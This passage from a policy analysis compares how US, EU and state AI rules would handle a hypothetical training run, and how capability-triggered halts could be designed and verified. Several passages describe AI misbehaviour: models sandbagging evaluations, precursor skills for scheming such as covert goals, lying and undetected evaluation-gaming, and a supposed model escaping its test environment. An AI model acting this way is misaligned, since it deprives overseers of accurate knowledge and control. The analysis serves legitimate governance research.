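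The states would still receive the internal-use summaries on day 151, the only reports under the EU and state rules that might mention what the model can do. If the company shelved the model on day 120 and nobody ever used it, the summaries would have nothing to cover.

New York might receive no summary in any case, because its law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A company that did all its training and research elsewhere would have no duties in New York for a model it never released there.

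The capability notice under H.R. 9477 would still be due on day 67, because the requirement doesn't depend on release. Under the revoked order, the developer would also have given the same answers on day 104. H.R. 9925 would still require the internal-use summary and the verifier's work, which covers internal use as well as products.

It is also unclear whether H.R. 9925 covers a model that the company shelves. The bill defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and the company could argue that a shelved model was neither. But the bill also lets the Secretary suspend a model's development, a power that would achieve little if the definition excluded models in training. The sponsors could remove the doubt by mentioning development in the definition.

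### The run uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Now suppose the company finds a more efficient method and reaches the same cyber result with a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, also over 120 days. If efficiency triples every year, as assumed, a reduction in compute this large would take about three years and four months.

Almost none of the rows in the table apply to this model. It isn't a frontier model under the three state laws or H.R. 9925, so they don't require an internal-use summary or release report for it. The company still files disclosure statements because of its other models. The revoked order required notification for training runs above 10^26 operations or large computing clusters, so this run alone wouldn't have required it.

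In the EU, the company owes no notice if it follows the Commission's guidelines. On the stronger reading of the Act, a notice would be due on day 74 if the day-60 tests showed the model's overall capabilities matched those of the most advanced models. But if the model were exceptionally good at hacking and mediocre at everything else, the company would have a good argument that no notice was due on either reading.

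H.R. 9477 could cover the small model, but not under the designation assumed here, which includes only models above 10^26 operations. That designation works well for the original run. Commerce could cover the small model by also designating any model from a leading developer that reaches a set score on a hacking test. The company would then have to report by day 67, as before, if it ran the test.

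### An intruder steals the weights

In the last variation, the original run goes ahead as planned, but an intruder copies the finished model's weights on day 130. The company discovers the theft that day, and nobody is hurt.

Under H.R. 9925, the company would have to tell the Under Secretary about the theft by day 133. The EU's Code gives it until day 135 to tell the AI Office, and H.R. 9477 would give it until day 137 to tell the Commerce Secretary. The revoked order had no separate deadline for thefts. Information about how weights were protected belonged in the quarterly answers, which would next be due on day 195.

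California, New York and Illinois would require no incident report, because the theft injured nobody. Suppose the thieves use the model to attack a hospital on day 200, injuring a patient, and the company learns on day 210 that its model was involved. The report would be due on day 213 in New York and Illinois. In California it would be due on day 225, which is 95 days after the company discovered the theft.

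How officials should respond to the theft depends heavily on the day-60 result. The theft of a model that writes good marketing copy mainly harms the company, but a stolen model that can break into well-defended systems threatens anyone who runs them. The EU's Code and H.R. 9925 set shorter deadlines for theft reports, but officials under either regime might not have had the cyber result by then. Under H.R. 9477, Commerce would have known since day 67 what the model could do, so it could warn likely targets as soon as it heard about the theft.

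If the intruder had instead copied the unfinished weights on day 30, when the run had used 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, neither bill would have required a report. The model would have been below the threshold in H.R. 9925 and outside the assumed designation under H.R. 9477. The EU's five-day deadline would still have applied, because its incident rules cover such a model from the start of pre-training.

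## What a capability-triggered halt would need to be told

In the invented run, the Commerce Department would receive a capability notice under H.R. 9477 within a week of the day-60 test. Stopping the run would take longer because officials would need time to check the finding and decide what to do. The model may have gained the ability days before the test, and it would keep training throughout this period unless someone paused it.

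### From an ability to a halt

A model acquires a dangerous ability at some point during training, usually without anyone noticing. The developer then runs its next scheduled test. Its staff interpret the result, which may mean repeating the test and reading the model's answers to rule out a mistake. They tell an authority, which checks the finding and decides whether to order a halt. In the worst case the ability appears just after a test, so a full interval passes before the next one:

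longest delay = test interval + analysis time + reporting time + decision time

With a test every 14 days and seven days for each of the three later steps, the longest delay between an ability appearing and the halt is 14 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 35 days. The invented run uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the model would train on 8.75 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, or 29% of the whole run. An ability that appeared after day 85 might not lead to a halt before training ended. On average, an ability would appear midway between two tests, so the average delay is 28 days.

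The next table changes only the reporting time.

| Reporting time | Longest delay | Computation used in the meantime | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 29 days | 7.25 × 10^25 FLOP | 24% |
| 7 days | 35 days | 8.75 × 10^25 FLOP | 29% |
| 14 days | 42 days | 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP | 35% |
| 90 days | 118 days | 2.95 × 10^26 FLOP | 98% |

A developer that reports once a quarter could finish nearly the whole training run before officials acted. Once reporting takes only a week, speeding it up further would save little time. Weekly tests would shorten the longest delay by seven days, slightly more than next-day reporting would.

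Governments can pass on urgent warnings much faster than this. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send the President and other top officials intelligence about urgent threats. In its first year, it cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Checking a claim about a model would take longer than delivering it, because officials would need access to the model and people who can repeat the test.

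A developer could also suspend the run while officials decide. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends something similar for a government-run AI project, where any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately. Whoever stopped it might have to justify the pause to internal risk and compliance teams within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. If a developer had to pause its run when it sent a capability notice, the model would train for at most 21 days after gaining the ability, instead of 35.

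A false alarm would leave the chips idle for two weeks. At the 2024 rental price Heim and Koessler used, the idle time would cost about $25 million, compared with $210 million for the whole run. That seems acceptable for an occasional mistake, but not for one every month.

### Which signal should stop a run?

A compute limit of 10^26 FLOP would have stopped the hypothetical run on day 40, which was 20 days before the alarming test. It would also have stopped the training of a harmless model of the same size, but not the version that reached the same ability with 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

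*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that compute should be the main trigger for a pause, because tests for dangerous capabilities can't reveal ways of failing that nobody has thought of. A compute limit doesn't require anyone to foresee the danger, but it works only if it is low enough to stop training before the danger appears, and nobody knows how low that is. For a danger that evaluators already understand, such as hacking, a test gives much more direct evidence than the amount of compute does.

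A halt after an incident would be too late to prevent that harm, but it could prevent more. If a model escaped its test environment and attacked another company, officials would have good reason to order a halt to training its successor until the developer could explain the escape.

A dangerous capability can be found before it causes harm, but only after the model has acquired it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers this a serious problem. Developers train a large model by running many copies of its weights on different chips, and they save more copies along the way. Nobody yet has a reliable way to prove to outsiders that a developer has deleted them all. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it afterwards. Barnett therefore thinks governments should use a compute limit to stop such models from being trained at all.

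That is a good reason to act early, but a later halt would still keep the model from becoming more capable. To make the halt effective, officials would need to know not only the model's test score but also where the developer keeps copies of the weights, who can use them, and whether the company is already using the model internally. They would also need the power to restrict internal use, which the FRONTIER Act would provide. Otherwise a company could stop training the model and use it to design the next one.

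### Developers that don't look

If a company only has to report the dangerous capabilities it finds, it has a reason not to look for them. A halt strengthens that reason, because a bad result could then stop a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The company could avoid the halt without hiding anything, by postponing a test until training was over or choosing an easier one.

Lawmakers could respond by requiring tests at fixed intervals of compute. In the invented run, a test every 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP would mean one every 14 days. A company that doubled its number of chips would have to test every seven days, so the model could never train for more than 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP between tests. Deadlines set in days would not shorten, so at double speed the run would use 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP during the 21 days of analysis, reporting and decision, twice as much as before.

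Companies have tended instead to space their tests by multiples of effective compute. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's framework called for a test at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. In a steady run, the gaps between these tests keep growing. If algorithms don't improve during the invented run, a company that tests at each doubling might test on days 15, 30, 60 and 120. An ability that appeared on day 61 would go unnoticed for 59 days. With fourfold steps, the company could test on day 30 and not again until day 120.

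Frequent testing costs more, especially for the most realistic tests. Hastings-Woodhouse wants evaluators to develop "limit evals", which would measure abilities that could cause large-scale damage, such as guiding an amateur through the whole process of making and using a biological weapon. These would probably be too expensive to run every fortnight. A developer could run quick tests at each fixed step and run the expensive ones only after a worrying score.

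A company can also run a required test badly, for example by giving the model too little time or leaving out the software tools that a real attacker would use. The rule should therefore specify how hard evaluators must try, and let someone else repeat the test. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes government evaluations and audit teams embedded in AI companies, similar to the compliance monitors who work inside some financial firms. Barnett suggests resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An inspector in the building would see results as the developer got them, so reporting could take almost no time.

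### Tests that miss an ability

Even a conscientious developer can misjudge what a model is able to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating advanced AI systems as still young, and notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities after a system's release. Under a capability-triggered halt, a missed ability would let a dangerous run continue, and a false alarm would stop a harmless one.

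Repeating a test reduces errors that are due to chance. If a test misses a dangerous ability one time in five, and the misses are independent, two tests will both miss it only 4% of the time. But the misses may share a cause, because a model that can recognise a test may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and it could do so every time. Ten reassuring results would then be hardly more informative than one. *The Singapore Consensus* lists efficient ways to infer suppressed abilities as a problem for future research, so a halt can't rely on them yet.

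Lawmakers could leave room for error by setting the reporting line below the halting line, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. The longer the delay, the larger the gap needs to be. If a model's score on a hacking test rises by half a point a day and training should stop at 60 points, the score would rise by 17.5 points during a 35-day delay. If the test might also underestimate the model by 10 points, the developer should report at about 32. With a 118-day delay, the score would rise by 59 points, so the developer would have to report at a score of 1 even if the test were perfect. A slow reporting system would therefore need a line so low that nearly every model crossed it.

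This arithmetic assumes steady progress. If the score jumped from 20 to 70 between two tests, no buffer of this kind would help.

As an alternative to relying on a single score, Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose breaking each dangerous capability down into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills it requires. Developers would report each skill when internal tests first found it. Their example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share. A model can't plan to undermine oversight unless it can reason about others having power over it. Later skills include achieving goals covertly and lying about its abilities, and the last is gaming evaluations undetected.

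The example strongly supports early reporting, because a model that has reached the last step can defeat the test that would reveal it. Reporting the earliest steps would tell officials little, though, because they include being able to achieve goals, which most current models can do to some extent. A workable list would begin with skills that only a few models have. It would also need evidence that models acquire the skills in that order, since a model might reach a dangerous ability by a route the list doesn't include.

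Hastings-Woodhouse also considers changing what happens when a test is inconclusive. Technical teams would have to present a safety case before moving to the next stage of development. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead wouldn't pose an intolerable risk. If they couldn't make the case, the work would stop. This rule would be much more robust against sandbagging because it wouldn't require a test to prove that the model was dangerous. But Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. The rule would probably stop some harmless models too.

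### What happens to the reports

Developers may fear that officials will use their reports against them. Legal protection against such use can make developers more candid, but it can also make a halt harder to enforce, as the limits in H.R. 9477 show. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by letting officials repeat the developer's test. The government would then have its own evidence for a halt order and wouldn't need to rely on the developer's report in court.

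Legal immunity wouldn't remove a company's largest fear, which is that an honest report will trigger a halt and set it back by months while its rivals carry on. Some companies will be tempted to stay silent, so employees have to be able to speak up. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some US whistleblower protections require evidence of a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to show when experts disagree about the risks. One proposal would instead protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. California's SB 53 uses wording close to "substantial and specific danger", so an employee there who reports an ambiguous result takes a legal risk.

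A report could also leak. If thieves learn which company has a model that can break into well-defended systems, they know whose weights to steal. A rival company that learns of the model might train faster. Pistillo and Stix propose sending reports to government AI safety institutes, which don't compete with developers. The institutes would tighten security as a capability approached the danger threshold, and classify the information if necessary.

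Too much secrecy also does harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, argues that detailed results give outsiders time to prepare safeguards and speed up defensive technologies. A hospital can't fix its computer systems in response to a report it never sees. Officials could keep the test methods secret but warn likely targets about the capability.

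Whether the reports would overwhelm officials depends mostly on what developers have to send. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield expected regulators to be able to focus on five to ten large companies, each carrying out one or two of the largest training runs a year. Ten companies with two 120-day runs each, tested every fortnight, would produce about 160 sets of results a year, or three a week. A small expert team could read those, but it couldn't keep up if developers also had to report every time a coding agent tried to open a forbidden folder.

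### Comparing the published designs

Researchers have proposed several ways to combine these elements. In Al Ramiah and colleagues' design, a compute limit stops training, and capability tests are used only to adjust the limit. If a new model matched an older one on a broad set of tests using half the compute, regulators would lower the limit. They would also leave a substantial safety margin, because the tests are imprecise. Even this design requires capability reports, since regulators couldn't keep the limit up to date without knowing what models below it can do.

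Belfield starts from reporting duties like those in Executive Order 14110 and adds reports from data centres on how customers use their chips. Regulators might later have to approve each training run in advance and each model before release. Independent evaluators would test models throughout training. Regulators could refuse either approval, but an alarming test result on day 60 of a run would come after the first approval and before the second. To stop that run, regulators would need a separate power to intervene during training.

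*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that includes such a power. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit the invented run would reach in under ten hours. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a country would have to send an international technical body the code, the data and a compute estimate. The body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

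Scher and colleagues would prefer to base training limits on a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. Their design therefore uses compute limits to address the capabilities nobody can predict, and adds monitoring for those evaluators can observe once training has begun.

The table compares what each design would tell the authorities and what would stop a run.

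| Design | What the authorities learn | What stops a run |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Who makes, buys and uses advanced chips | A compute limit |
| Belfield | Planned runs, security, data-centre use and test results | Breaking set standards, such as the duty to give notice |
| Scher and colleagues | Code, data and compute before training; copies of the model on request | A compute limit, an inspector's refusal or a pause order |
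| Hastings-Woodhouse | Results at regular intervals, at each compute step and when a listed ability appears | Technical staff, the President or a failed safety case |
| Pistillo and Stix | Each precursor skill when the developer first finds it | Nothing; the design covers information only |
| Barnett | Capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware | Nothing at first; the reports help governments decide when to impose a compute limit |

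The combined designs are the most convincing. Officials learn from compute notices which runs to watch, regular tests produce the findings, and a low reporting threshold gives officials time to check them. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest to combining all three, but for a project that the government controls. A private company would have competitors to worry about and a stronger reason to resist a pause, so officials would need inspection rights and legal powers that the leader of a government project might not need.

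### A halt agreed between states

If one country stops a dangerous run, its leaders will want to know that a rival country would do the same, so the finding has to reach others besides the national authority. Scher and colleagues propose a technical body that would share information about declared runs with both the United States and China. Barnett suggests that countries start by exchanging information about their models' abilities and the locations of large data centres, which could build trust before any formal agreement.

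Sharing a test result with a rival is risky because it may reveal how to produce a dangerous ability or which company to steal from. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) divides what national safety institutes know into information they should share by default, case by case, or only within a relationship of strong trust. A new weapons ability would probably belong in the last group. Pistillo and Stix would rely on existing arrangements for exchanging classified information, but those mostly connect allies and would help less between the United States and China. Two rivals could agree to share less, with each reporting that a model had crossed an agreed line and that training had stopped, but not how the model gained the ability.

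The other country could check the second part of that statement. Inspectors can see whether a data centre's chips are running, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Checking that a country has reported every crossing is much harder. Counting chips shows how much training could have taken place, but not what the resulting model can do. Inspectors would have to test a copy of the model themselves. They would also have to make sure that the copy was the real one, which they could do by rerunning part of the declared training and comparing the results.

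Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors would be present at the training site, and both would have to approve a run in writing before it began. Once training had started, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, this would let either country block an order to pause its own company's run. The treaty is therefore strictest before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. The drafters could fix this by letting a pause order stand unless both countries voted to lift it.

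Inspectors can test only the models they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and divide verification into watching known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first of these tasks to become unworkable as the compute needed for a dangerous model fell. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located facilities housing only 15% of the total. Its survey looked for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could probably find more.

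Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At their rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second each, 10,000 H100s would take 117 days to perform 10^26 operations, or about eight months at half that speed. A country could therefore train a model with that much computation in a facility that satellites might miss. The invented run would need at least 29,000 such chips, so it would be harder to hide.

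A halt also gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have agreed to pause. If one secretly restarts, the other must notice and respond before the cheating country reaches the level at which the leader stopped. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach that level. In one numerical example, the countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months. That figure depends on the numbers chosen, but the same problem would arise in any halt that let countries keep adding computing power.

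The delay formula applies here too, with the time between inspections replacing the test interval. If a secret project needs 120 days to catch up, a 35-day delay leaves 85 days to respond. If the project's computing power doubles, it needs only 60 days, and the same delay leaves 25. A 118-day delay would leave two days in the first case. In the second, the project would catch up 58 days before anyone decided what to do.
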